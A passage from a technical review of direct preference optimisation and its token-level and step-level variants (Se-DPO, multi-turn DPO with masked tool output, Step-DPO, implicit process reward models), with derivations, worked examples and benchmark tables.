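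Rewards fluctuated most where the reference model was uncertain about the next token. Zhao and colleagues measured this uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. They found a rank correlation of 0.86 between entropy and the variance of a token's reward over the second half of training. Where entropy is high, a large log-ratio may therefore be weak evidence of quality.

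They suggest that the emphasis on line breaks that Chen and colleagues found reflects an early stage of training rather than an inherent weakness of the implicit reward. This is possible, but their measurements come from chat data and do not show that the rewards move from line breaks to important numbers as training continues. A ranking can also stabilise while still being wrong.

#### Weighting tokens by their implicit reward

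Their method, Se-DPO, multiplies each token's implicit reward $\hat r_t$ by a credit weight $c_t$ inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Se-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\sum_t c_t^{w}\,\hat r_t^{w}-\sum_t c_t^{l}\,\hat r_t^{l}\right)$$

The superscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the chosen and rejected responses. After a short phase of ordinary DPO, a very small neural network computes each token's weight from the size of its implicit reward and the reference model's entropy at that position. The weights average 1 within each response, so they redistribute credit without changing its overall amount. DPO already runs the policy and the reference model on every pair, so training took only about 7% longer.

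On Llama 3 8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, rose from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6% with Se-DPO. It was only 41.2% when the weights were computed once early in training and then frozen, which supports updating them. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored from 1 to 10, Se-DPO did worse than DPO, scoring 6.9 against 8.2. Zhao and colleagues give scores by category for the version of Se-DPO trained with labels from another reward model. It scored above 9 on writing and role-play but 4.5 on reasoning, 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on mathematics. They give no corresponding scores for DPO, so it is unclear how much of the weakness comes from the new weights, but the results give no reason to expect a benefit for reasoning.

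The theoretical justification for Se-DPO also has a gap. Zhao and colleagues begin with a separate KL coefficient $\beta_t$ for each position and define the weight as $c_t=\beta/\beta_t$. In that objective, a token's reward contains its log-ratio multiplied by $\beta_t$, which equals $\hat r_t$ divided by $c_t$, but the loss multiplies $\hat r_t$ by $c_t$. They acknowledge a different problem: the normalising terms for the individual positions do not cancel between two responses, because the derivation optimises each position as if nothing followed it. With the Bellman equation these terms would cancel if $\beta_t$ depended only on the text so far and not on the token chosen next. However, the size of the implicit reward, which determines the weight, does depend on that token. Se-DPO is therefore better understood as a heuristic that tends to strengthen training on tokens whose probabilities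 have already moved a lot.

*TLRS-DPO* (2026) also starts from the per-token log-ratios. It uses them to estimate a risk for each token and adds a correction based on these estimates to the ordinary loss. Methods of this kind all rely on the particular way the log-ratio divides the reward among tokens. Zhao and colleagues call this division a canonical convention, reproducible for a given policy and reference model, and do not claim that their method would behave the same under other potentials.

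### When a tool writes part of the solution

The token-level derivation assumes that the model's action alone determines the next state. This holds when the model writes the entire solution. It can fail when the model calls a tool, such as a Python interpreter or a search engine, and the tool's output is added to the text that the next step builds on.

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) treat each turn of the model, such as some reasoning followed by a piece of code, as one action $a_h$, and the tool's output as an observation $o_h$. The probability of a trajectory is then the product of the model's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for the observations. The environment's probabilities are the same under the policy and the reference model, so they cancel in the ratio, and the implicit reward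 should include only the model's own tokens.

Ordinary DPO includes the tool's output in the loss as if the model had written it. Training can then reduce the loss by changing the probability the policy assigns to an error message in a rejected solution, without changing any of the policy's own actions. Xiong and colleagues' multi-turn DPO masks the tool's output, so its tokens stay in the model's context but do not count in the loss.

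Masking is enough only if the same action in the same state always produces the same observation. Otherwise the value of the next state is partly a matter of luck, and the sum over a solution with $H$ turns becomes

$$u(x,y)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}+V^*(s_1)+\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V^*(s_{h+1})-\mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big[V^*(s_{h+1})\big]\Big)$$

Here $u$ is the reward of the whole trajectory and $s_1$ is the prompt. The value of the prompt cancels within a pair, as before. The last sum compares the value of each state that actually followed with the average value over all observations the tool could have returned. This sum does not cancel, because the tool may have returned more favourable observations for one solution in the pair than for the other.

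Suppose a model must search for a figure, and the search returns a useful page half of the time. The model always answers correctly with the page and incorrectly without it. The state after the search is worth 1 or 0, with an average of 0.5, so luck contributes +0.5 to the correct solution and −0.5 to the incorrect one, which accounts for the entire difference in reward. The model did the same thing both times, and the optimal policy would have log-ratios of zero throughout. The DPO loss still pushes the two solutions' log-ratios apart, assigning credit or blame to tokens that had no influence on the result.

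The assumption is usually safe for mathematics with a Python interpreter, since the same code normally gives the same output. Xiong and colleagues trained four models on GSM8K and MATH problems in this setting, with three rounds of sampling, answer checking and preference training. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, then MATH.

| Model | Fine-tuned model | DPO including tool output | DPO with tool output masked |
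|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Masking improved every result, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. It also improved KTO in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Xiong and colleagues attribute part of the difference to badly written code that produces long, abnormal output, which the unmasked loss trains the model to predict. Masking probably has a real benefit, since it helped consistently across four models, but the models are small by current standards and two are closely related.

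These experiments test masking but not the case where observations are random. For that case, Xiong and colleagues propose training another network to estimate the value of each state, using those estimates to calculate the luck term, and subtracting the difference in luck between the two solutions as a margin in the loss. They leave this for future work and note that it would make DPO less distinct from conventional reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues list multi-turn conversation among the promising applications of their derivation, but it would need such a correction because the model's messages do not determine the person's replies.

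## Preferences between single steps

Whole-solution labels give DPO only indirect information about which steps matter, so several methods collect preferences between individual steps. The loss stays almost the same, with the problem and the steps written so far as the prompt and two candidate next steps as the responses. The labels are harder to adapt because most steps contain no answer that a checker could grade, as it would a finished solution. The labeller therefore needs another standard for comparing steps.

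### Two models of what a labeller compares

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem earlier, when they asked people to compare short clips of behaviour, called segments. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two accounts of how people choose. In the partial return model, people prefer the segment with more reward, while in the regret model they prefer the one that departs less from optimal decisions. Both models pass the difference between the segments through the logistic function, as Bradley-Terry does.

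Suppose an agent on a grid loses one point per move until it reaches a goal. One segment shows two moves towards the goal and a second shows two moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. The regret is 0 for the first segment and 4 for the second, because the agent loses two points moving away and two more moving back. The regret model therefore predicts that about 98% of choices will favour the first segment.

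Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward attainable from state $s$, and let the advantage $A^*(s,a)$ be the change in attainable reward when the agent takes action $a$ there. Regret is the summed advantage with its sign reversed. If every action leads to one fixed next state, the values of the intermediate states cancel, as in the telescoping sum of the previous section:

$$\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})-V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

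Two complete solutions to the same problem start in the same state and end in states with no further reward. Their summed advantages therefore differ by the same amount as their total rewards, so the model based on advantages and the model based on rewards predict the same preference. This is why the original derivation of DPO did not require a choice between them. For unfinished solutions, the values of the final states differ, and the models can disagree.

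#### Evidence from human choices

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people who compared short drives of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and road surfaces and obstacles carried smaller penalties. Participants first learned the rules and practised driving. Excluding those who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out choices, the regret model had an average log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the segment that improved the van's prospects more.

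The researchers also used each model to learn a reward function. With about 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With several hundred, both models always did.

This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward inside a segment, at least when they know the task well. It does not show that they can do so for a half-finished proof, where they would have to judge how likely the remaining steps are to succeed. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model assumes labellers recognise good decisions, and that this assumption becomes less plausible as labellers' expertise falls.

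They also prove that regret preferences contain enough information to recover the set of optimal policies, while partial return preferences sometimes do not. One of their counterexamples applies to reasoning. If every step earned one extra point, comparisons between single steps would stay the same, because the point cancels within each pair. But the best policy could change, because longer solutions would earn more.

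In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that if people judge by regret but the training procedure assumes partial return, the procedure learns the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. An exact advantage function would do no harm as a reward, because it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. Further reinforcement learning would be unnecessary, since the agent could pick the action with the highest advantage in each state.

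A learned advantage function can cause problems when its maximum in some state is not zero. DPO's log-ratios cannot have the corresponding error, because the policy's next-token probabilities must sum to 1 in every state. This constraint is the KL-penalised counterpart of requiring the maximum advantage to be zero.

### Which step labels suit DPO

For a chosen step $s^w$ and a rejected step $s^l$ that both follow the steps $s_{<k}$, the DPO loss is

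$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^w\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^w\mid x,s_{<k})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^l\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^l\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)$$

Under the best policy, a step's log-ratio times $\beta$ equals the step's reward plus the change in soft value. The loss therefore leads to the best policy if labellers follow the regret model with soft values. If they judge steps by partial return instead, it does so only when the two steps lead to states with equal soft value.

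In the egg problem, suppose labellers compare 36 with 35 as the first product. The reward is 1 for a right final answer, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the reference model writes 36 with probability 0.8. The result depends on what the labellers compare:

| Basis of the preference | 36 preferred to 35 | Probability of 36 after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward earned so far | 50% | 0.80 |
| Regret, assuming a perfect continuation | 50% | 0.80 |
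| Regret with soft values | 45% | 0.73 |
| Truth of the step (1 point if true) | 73% | 0.97 |

Only regret with soft values reproduces the exact solution's 0.73. Ordinary regret rates 36 and 35 as equally good because a perfect solver could still reach 31 after either. Such ties occur constantly in free text, since a writer can correct almost any mistake in the next sentence. Soft values avoid these ties by counting how far the policy would have to depart from the reference model to reach the right answer.

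Labelling steps by whether they are true would serve a different objective, one that rewards true steps whatever the final answer. The comparison would still have to include the soft value of what follows, as well as the points earned so far. If every true step earns one point, 36 earns 1 and leaves a soft value of 0.80, while 35 earns nothing and leads only to the false statement 35−5=31. DPO should therefore learn a gap of 1.80, rather than the gap of 1 in points earned so far.

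When the reward is either right or wrong, developers can rank two steps that follow the same beginning without calculating soft values. The soft value after a step increases with the reference model's chance of reaching the right answer from there, so developers can sample continuations of each step from the reference model and compare success rates. With enough samples, this ranks the steps correctly, but it doesn't give the correct size of the gap between their implicit rewards. If the step with the higher success rate always wins, the loss keeps widening that gap without limit, as it does with labels from an answer checker.

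One remedy is a fractional label. With $\Delta V$ for the difference in reward plus soft value and $\Delta\hat r$ for the difference in implicit reward, the loss would be

$$-\sigma(\Delta V)\log\sigma(\Delta\hat r)-\sigma(-\Delta V)\log\sigma(-\Delta\hat r)$$

This loss has its minimum at $\Delta\hat r=\Delta V$, so a step that raises the chance of success from 90% to 95% has much less influence than one that prevents otherwise certain failure.

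Regret labels also allow comparisons between steps that start from different states, because the advantage subtracts the value of the starting state. Contrastive preference learning, a method known mainly from robotics, uses this property to train a policy directly on regret-based preferences between segments. Most reasoning methods do not need this property, because they compare steps that start from the same state.

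### The case against rejecting whole solutions

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Step-DPO* that preferences between whole solutions suit mathematics poorly. Most wrong solutions begin correctly and go wrong partway through, so when DPO rejects the whole solution, it may also penalise the correct steps before the error. Lai and colleagues describe this as significant noise.

As the previous section showed, the terms for an identical beginning cancel, so the argument applies only to correct steps after the two texts diverge.

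But how much damage does the penalty on those steps do over many pairs? Suppose a developer draws two solutions at random and keeps them if one is right and one is wrong. Let $q$ be the reference model's overall success rate and $q_s$ its success rate after a particular first step $s$. The chance that $s$ appears in the chosen solution, minus the chance that it appears in the rejected one, is

$$2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)\,(q_s-q)$$

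At the start of training, when all pairs have equal weight, this difference determines the net push on the step. A correct step that makes success more likely than average gains probability, even though it sometimes appears in rejected solutions. Two equally good wordings of the same step receive no net push. For most correct steps, the penalty from appearing in rejected solutions is therefore random noise, which decreases with more pairs.

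Real datasets often contain only one pair per problem, so the noise can be large. Step-level pairs with a shared beginning remove this noise and can also prevent the systematic push against the correct product, 36, in the egg problem.

### Correcting the first wrong step

To build pairs for Step-DPO, Lai and colleagues had a model solve problems in numbered steps and kept the solutions with wrong answers. People or GPT-4 then checked each solution from the top until they found the first incorrect step, which became the rejected step. The original model wrote several continuations from the last correct step. If a continuation reached the right answer, its first step became the chosen step. Since a right answer can follow a bad step, Lai and colleagues also describe checking the chosen step by hand or with GPT-4.

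Applied to the egg problem, this procedure would start from solution B and identify 30 as the first error. It would then sample new continuations after "3×12=36" until one produced 31. Training would raise the probability of 31 relative to 30, without comparing 36 with 35. The procedure would not use solution C, because its final answer is right, so Step-DPO would do little to correct its false steps.

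The labels mix two standards, whether a step is true and whether it leads to a right answer. A judge rejects a step because it is false, while the chosen step must meet both standards. The two usually agree for a simple calculation, but they can conflict in long reasoning traces, where a model may try a wrong approach and then correct itself. Of the 24 physics solutions discussed earlier that reached the correct answer despite a flaw, eight had their error in an exploratory branch or repaired it later. If such a trace ended in a wrong answer for some other reason, a search for the first error could lead to rejecting a step that did not cause the wrong answer.

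#### Results against whole-solution DPO

Lai and colleagues compared the two losses on MATH, using 5,000 training pairs for each. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Fine-tuned model | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

The test set has 5,000 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of problems. The difference for the 7-billion-parameter model is close to that size. The larger model's lead of 1.6 points over DPO is better evidence, although it comes from a single comparison.

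With the full set of 10,000 step pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model reached 64.7%, while the smaller model stayed at 55.8%. Across six fine-tuned models from different families, Step-DPO raised accuracy on MATH by 1.0 to 3.0 points, and models with 70 billion parameters or more gained the most. It added at most 1.1 points on GSM8K, where most of these models already scored around 90%.

Step-DPO also helped Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which had already been through extensive preference training. Its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 70.8% on MATH and from 47.0% to 50.1% on Odyssey-MATH, a set of harder competition problems. However, it solved only four of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, down from five. None of these additional results include a comparison with a model trained on whole-solution pairs, so they show that Step-DPO can improve a model but not that step labels are the reason.

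### Other ways to label steps

Finding the first error takes a capable judge. According to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Step-Controlled DPO generates synthetic negative examples at specified steps of a solution. The developer therefore knows where the rejected text goes wrong without having to search for the error. But errors produced on purpose may differ from those the model makes on its own, in which case training would target mistakes it was already unlikely to make.

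According to the survey, step-aware methods produce more faithful and interpretable reasoning than training on final answers alone. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks cannot establish this, because a model can get more answers right without its written steps becoming a more accurate account of how it reached them, as the cases of memorised answers showed.

#### Values from sampled continuations

Tree search supplies step labels without looking for errors. It starts from the problem, generates several possible next steps, continues from the promising ones and estimates how good the outcomes are. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, describes MCTS-DPO as a typical case. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) spends more samples on branches that have done well so far. MCTS-DPO pairs steps with high estimated values and steps with low ones. Its estimates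 rely on the model's evaluation of its own work, so they may reflect the model's mistakes about which steps are sound.

The same survey describes CausalFlow, which works on tasks with long sequences of decisions. CausalFlow tests a step's effect on the result directly by changing the step and checking whether this prevents the failure. It then turns successful corrections into preference pairs. In the egg problem, replacing 30 with 31 would change the outcome, so 30 would count as the cause of failure.

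*CPL* (critical plan step learning, 2024) criticises first-error methods for exploring too few of the possible reasoning paths. It also observes that the difference in advantage varies greatly from pair to pair. Its loss, Step-APO, adds advantage estimates to DPO so that training can focus on the steps that matter most. This addresses a weakness of binary labels, which treat a small improvement in the chance of success the same as the difference between success and failure.

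*TPO* (2024) ranks lists of several branches from the trees instead of pairs, and adjusts each step's reward using correlation scores between steps to emphasise those that distinguish one solution from another. But the similarity between two steps doesn't show which is right. A wrong step can differ from a correct one by a single digit, as "36−5=30" does from "36−5=31", and two correct derivations may have hardly a word in common.

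#### Whose continuations determine the value

Success rates depend on the model that writes the rest of the solution. *GPO* (2025), which trains models on critical reasoning steps, includes a theorem about a conceptual version of step-level DPO in which the reference model's advantage determines the preferences. The resulting policy multiplies the reference probability of each step by $e^{A^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}/\beta}$ and rescales. This policy is close to the optimal policy of the original derivation but not generally identical to it.

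In the egg example with $\beta=0.5$, the theorem's policy would lower the probability of 36 from 0.80 to 0.65, while the exact optimum is 0.73. The reference model gets the subtraction after 36 wrong in 37.5% of cases, but the trained policy gets it wrong in only 7.5%. Labels based on the reference model make choosing 36 look riskier than it will be after training, because they include errors that training will largely remove. New samples from the updated policy would correct this.

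In the GPO experiments, the method's DPO version scored higher than ordinary DPO in all seven reported columns, by 1 to 7 points. The theorem's claim about the optimum concerns the conceptual version, so these gains do not test it.

Success rates need more care as reinforcement learning rewards than as a way to rank steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward without changing which policies are optimal, and that success rates, as estimates of the Q-function, can lead to a worse policy. The reference model's advantages sum to 0.3, −0.7 and 0.3 for solutions A, B and C, which are the outcome rewards minus the initial success rate of 0.7. Summing success rates instead counts the same early progress several times. A failed solution with success rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 after its three steps would total 1.8, while a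 correct one with 0.5 and 1 after its two steps would total 1.5.

Ranking two steps that continue the same partial solution by success rate or by advantage gives the same order, because the two measures differ only by the success rate before the step, which both steps share. Tree-search methods can therefore use either measure to build step pairs.

#### Training on every step

In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), Xu, Mao and colleagues object that Step-DPO trains only on the first wrong step and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. They train a process reward model on data the system generates itself, then use its scores for every step in a step-wise loss over the whole solution. This method uses more of each solution and doesn't need people or GPT-4 to locate errors, but its results depend on how well the process reward model scores steps.

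Weighting the steps also changes the theory. If $w_k$ is the weight of step $k$ in the loss, and $V_k^*$ is the soft value just before that step, the value terms in the weighted implicit reward add up to

$$\sum_k w_k\,(V^*_{k+1}-V^*_k)$$

The intermediate values cancel only when all weights are equal. With unequal weights, the original argument from preferences between whole solutions no longer justifies the loss, even if those weights improve training.

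Mohsin and colleagues used Step-DPO as a baseline, but with different labels from Lai and colleagues'. They obtained correctness labels from a process reward model trained on sampled continuations. A step counted as correct if it was consistent with the right final answer across at least eight completions. In the egg problem, 35 would pass such a test every time, while 36 would pass only 2% of the time if all eight completions had to succeed. A comparison with this baseline therefore tests labels based on later success, not labels from a judge who looks for the first false statement.

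### Labels, extra data or extra sampling

Lai and colleagues compare DPO and Step-DPO using the same number of pairs, but each step pair takes more work to produce. A judge reads the wrong solution to find the error, and the model writes further continuations from the point just before it. Step-DPO could do better because its labels identify errors, because the labels draw on GPT-4's knowledge of mathematics, or because the additional samples start at useful points in the solution.

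Restarting from a correct prefix can produce chosen examples for problems on which ordinary sampling rarely finds any. Suppose a solution has five steps, and the model gets each one right half of the time, provided all earlier steps were right. If a wrong step always ruins the result, an attempt from the beginning succeeds in 1 of 32 cases, while an attempt that starts after three correct steps succeeds in 1 of 4.

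Lai and colleagues also varied who wrote the chosen steps. With corrections by GPT-4, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.1%, hardly better than the 55.0% for whole-solution DPO. With corrections it had written itself, it reached 55.8%. They attribute the difference to the original model assigning low probability to GPT-4's text, which makes that text harder to learn. The differences are small, but they suggest that the benefit of correcting the first error depends on which model writes the correction.

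A cleaner test would be to train with both losses on the same step-level pairs, extended to full solutions with the text that follows each step. The shared beginnings would cancel in DPO, so the only difference from Step-DPO would be whether the tokens after the compared steps count. A second test could give whole-solution DPO as many samples as it took to build the step pairs. If DPO then performed as well as Step-DPO, the benefit of Step-DPO would lie mainly in where its samples came from.

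### Are outcome labels harder to learn from?

It seems natural that one label for a solution of $H$ steps should contain less information than $H$ labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* argues that the disadvantage is smaller than it looks. In the setting it analyses, each step has an unknown reward, and the learner sees only the total for each trajectory. The learner first finds the step rewards that best predict these totals, then uses them as if they had been observed. With $n$ trajectories, the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ differs from its true value by at most the order of

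$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The total reward lies between 0 and 1. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data does. Methods that observe every step's reward also depend on this coefficient. Outcome labels therefore cost only an extra factor that grows as a power of the number of steps, instead of exponentially.

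When different trajectories pass through the same states, the proof rules out an estimate whose sum is right on every observed trajectory but wrong on new combinations of steps. This could otherwise happen if the estimate were too high for early steps and too low for later ones. If several beginnings lead to a state and several endings follow it, the data contain many combinations of the two, so errors that cancel in one combination will show up in another.

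#### Coverage in written text

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, and the state records only the current step number. If the data come from random choices, each action appears half of the time at each step, so a policy that always takes the same action has a coverage coefficient of 2. The ratio for its complete trajectory is $2^{20}$, or about a million. The theorem improves on earlier results because it depends on the coverage coefficient instead of the trajectory ratio.

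Language models lose this advantage because the state is all the text written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* acknowledges that, for token-level DPO, coverage of states and actions essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories. The comparison between outcome and process labels still holds formally, since both depend on the same coefficient, but that coefficient may be very large.

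For problems with checkable answers, the best policy is better covered than this suggests. It raises the probability of each correct solution by at most a factor of $1/p$, where $p$ is the reference model's success rate. If that rate is 2%, the policy's coverage coefficient is at most 50, regardless of solution length. But the theorem for DPO uses the largest coefficient among all the policies that training might select.

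The result also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a whole solution has an absolute value of at most some fixed limit. With a limit of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a policy may change a solution's probability by a factor of up to about 22,000. Noise-free labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, and they push the policy towards the limit. The result therefore supports the claim that outcome labels need not be much worse in principle, but it gives little guidance on how many pairs a real DPO run requires.

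#### The cost of recovering step rewards

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate more precisely how much extra data outcome labels require. When each step can earn up to one point, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes on the order of $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ measures coverage. They prove a matching lower bound and attribute one of the four factors of $H$ to the missing step rewards. With preferences between trajectories, the number required depends on $H$ and $C$ in the same way, up to constants that depend on the preference model.

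This disadvantage does not apply directly to an ordinary answer checker. If the objective is a right final answer, the developer already knows that every step before the last has a reward of zero, so there are no hidden step rewards to recover. Step labels can still help by making value estimates less noisy or by adding a judge's knowledge, but these benefits differ from the one in the theorem.

Outcome labels become much less adequate when every step must be sound. Ren and Xie model this requirement by multiplying the step rewards, each 0 or 1. They prove that a learner may then need a number of trajectories that grows as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, even when each action is well covered. With 20 binary choices and one fully correct sequence, random attempts would succeed about once in a million, and failed attempts would not show which choices were right. Step labels would reveal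 each correct choice separately.

Learning from new attempts does not always remove the difficulty. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner which collects its own data can learn from outcome rewards when a few distributions of states and actions cover the behaviour of all candidate policies. They also construct a two-step problem in which outcome rewards require exponentially more samples than step rewards as the number of reward features grows. With step rewards, a learner can exploit a simple structure in the reward function that is hidden in the total reward.

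The exponential cases are problems on which random attempts almost never succeed. Preference pairs from an answer checker come from problems that the model solves some of the time, so the effect should be weaker there. Step labels are more useful on problems for which the model produces no correct solution, because a judge can still tell a sound first step from a false one.

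## Scoring reasoning steps with a model trained only on final answers

Step labels require either a capable judge or many sampled continuations. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that developers don't need them. They train a reward model on whole solutions marked right or wrong, but define its score as the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of two language models' probabilities. Computing the same log-ratio on a single step gives that step's score. They call the result an implicit process reward model and describe it as free because it needs no more data or training than an outcome reward model.

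*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any method that infers step rewards without step labels. One of its examples, FreePRM, derives rough step labels from whether the final answer was right. The log-ratio version has its own mathematical justification, which extends Rafailov and colleagues' token-level derivation from DPO to any loss that uses this form of reward.

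### The score of an unfinished solution

Let $q_t$ be the implicit reward of the first $t$ tokens of a solution:

$$q_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

A step's score is $q$ at the end of the step minus $q$ at its beginning. Proposition 3.1 in the paper relates $q_t$ to the rewards of the complete solutions that could follow:

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\left[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

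The expectation is over every way the reference model might complete the text. The right-hand side is a soft value, an average of the completed solutions' rewards that gives more weight to higher rewards.

The proof takes a few lines. By definition, $e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$ equals $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. If $z$ is the part of the solution after token $t$, this ratio splits into two factors:

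$$e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}=e^{q_t/\beta}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})}$$

All completions share the first factor. The average of the second over the reference model's completions is

$$\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})}=\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y_{\le t})=1$$

The expectation is therefore $e^{q_t/\beta}$, and taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the proposition.

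#### An identity for any two language models

The proof assumes only that the reference model gives nonzero probability to everything the policy can write, and that the policy's texts eventually end. It doesn't use labels, training or any notion of a right answer. For a policy trained to write like a lawyer, $q_t$ would be the exact soft value of writing like a lawyer.

A policy that has become worse at the egg problem might write A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With $\beta=0.5$, its implicit rewards are −0.46 for A, 0.35 for B and 0 for C. The policy and the reference model both write 36 as the first product with probability 0.8, so $q$ after "3×12=36" is 0. Averaging over completions gives the same value, since 0.625 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 2 = 1 and log 1 = 0. The proposition therefore holds exactly even though this scorer ranks the wrong solution, B, first.

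The proposition guarantees that the step scores fit the reward the model has learned, but whether that reward tracks correctness depends on the training. The score of a solution's beginning averages over its possible completions, most of which never appeared in the data, so errors in their rewards also affect the score. Even a perfect outcome reward would give the false product 35 a higher score than the true product 36, as the token-level calculation showed.

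### Between the average and the best continuation

Yuan and colleagues compare their scores with those of Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023 that samples several completions from each step and checks their answers. Math-Shepherd can label the step with the share of completions that succeed (a soft estimate) or with 1 if at least one succeeds (a hard estimate). Proposition 3.2 places $q_t$ between the corresponding quantities for the learned reward:

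$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]\;\le\;q_t\;\le\;\max_y\hat r(x,y)$$

Both the average and the maximum are taken over completions of the first $t$ tokens. The lower bound follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that an exponential average is at least as large as the ordinary one. The upper bound holds because no average exceeds the largest value. For a fixed reward, $\beta$ determines where $q_t$ falls between the two bounds.

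After "3×12=36" in the egg problem, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, the average is 0.625 and the maximum is 1. The soft value lies between them:

| $\beta$ | Soft value after 36 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.648 |
| 0.5 | 0.804 |
| 0.1 | 0.953 |
| 0.05 | 0.976 |

Yuan and colleagues see the middle position as an advantage because they think hard estimates overstate a step's value, while soft estimates understate it because sampled completions can fail after a sound step. But the bounds in the proposition use the learned reward and all possible completions, whereas Math-Shepherd checks whether a few sampled completions reach the correct answer. A score can therefore lie between the bounds and still be further from the step's true value than either of Math-Shepherd's estimates.

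Once both models are fixed, changing $\beta$ multiplies $q_t$ and its two bounds by the same factor, so it does not move $q_t$ closer to either bound. The choice of $\beta$ affects where $q_t$ lies between them only through training. Labels from an answer checker do not limit the gap between right and wrong solutions, so the position of $q_t$ depends largely on how far training has driven the log-ratios apart. It is near the average when the log-ratios are small and near the maximum when they are large.

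### Selecting among sampled solutions

For the main experiment, Yuan and colleagues took about 33,000 mathematics problems, sampled eight solutions to each from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and checked the answers. They trained the same model as a scorer with $\beta=0.05$ and one of four losses. DPO and NCA (noise contrastive alignment) used pairs of right and wrong solutions, while KTO and the cross-entropy classifier used single solutions, each labelled right or wrong.

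They tested the scorers on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, by best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N solutions and the scorer chooses one. Each solution got the score of its lowest-scoring step. The table gives each scorer's percentage accuracy with three generators at N = 64, and its average over all nine combinations of generator and N (4, 16 or 64). The figures are those first released in 2024.

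| Scorer | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |
| Implicit, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Implicit, NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Implicit, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, reimplemented | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
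| AutoPSV, reimplemented | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.7 |

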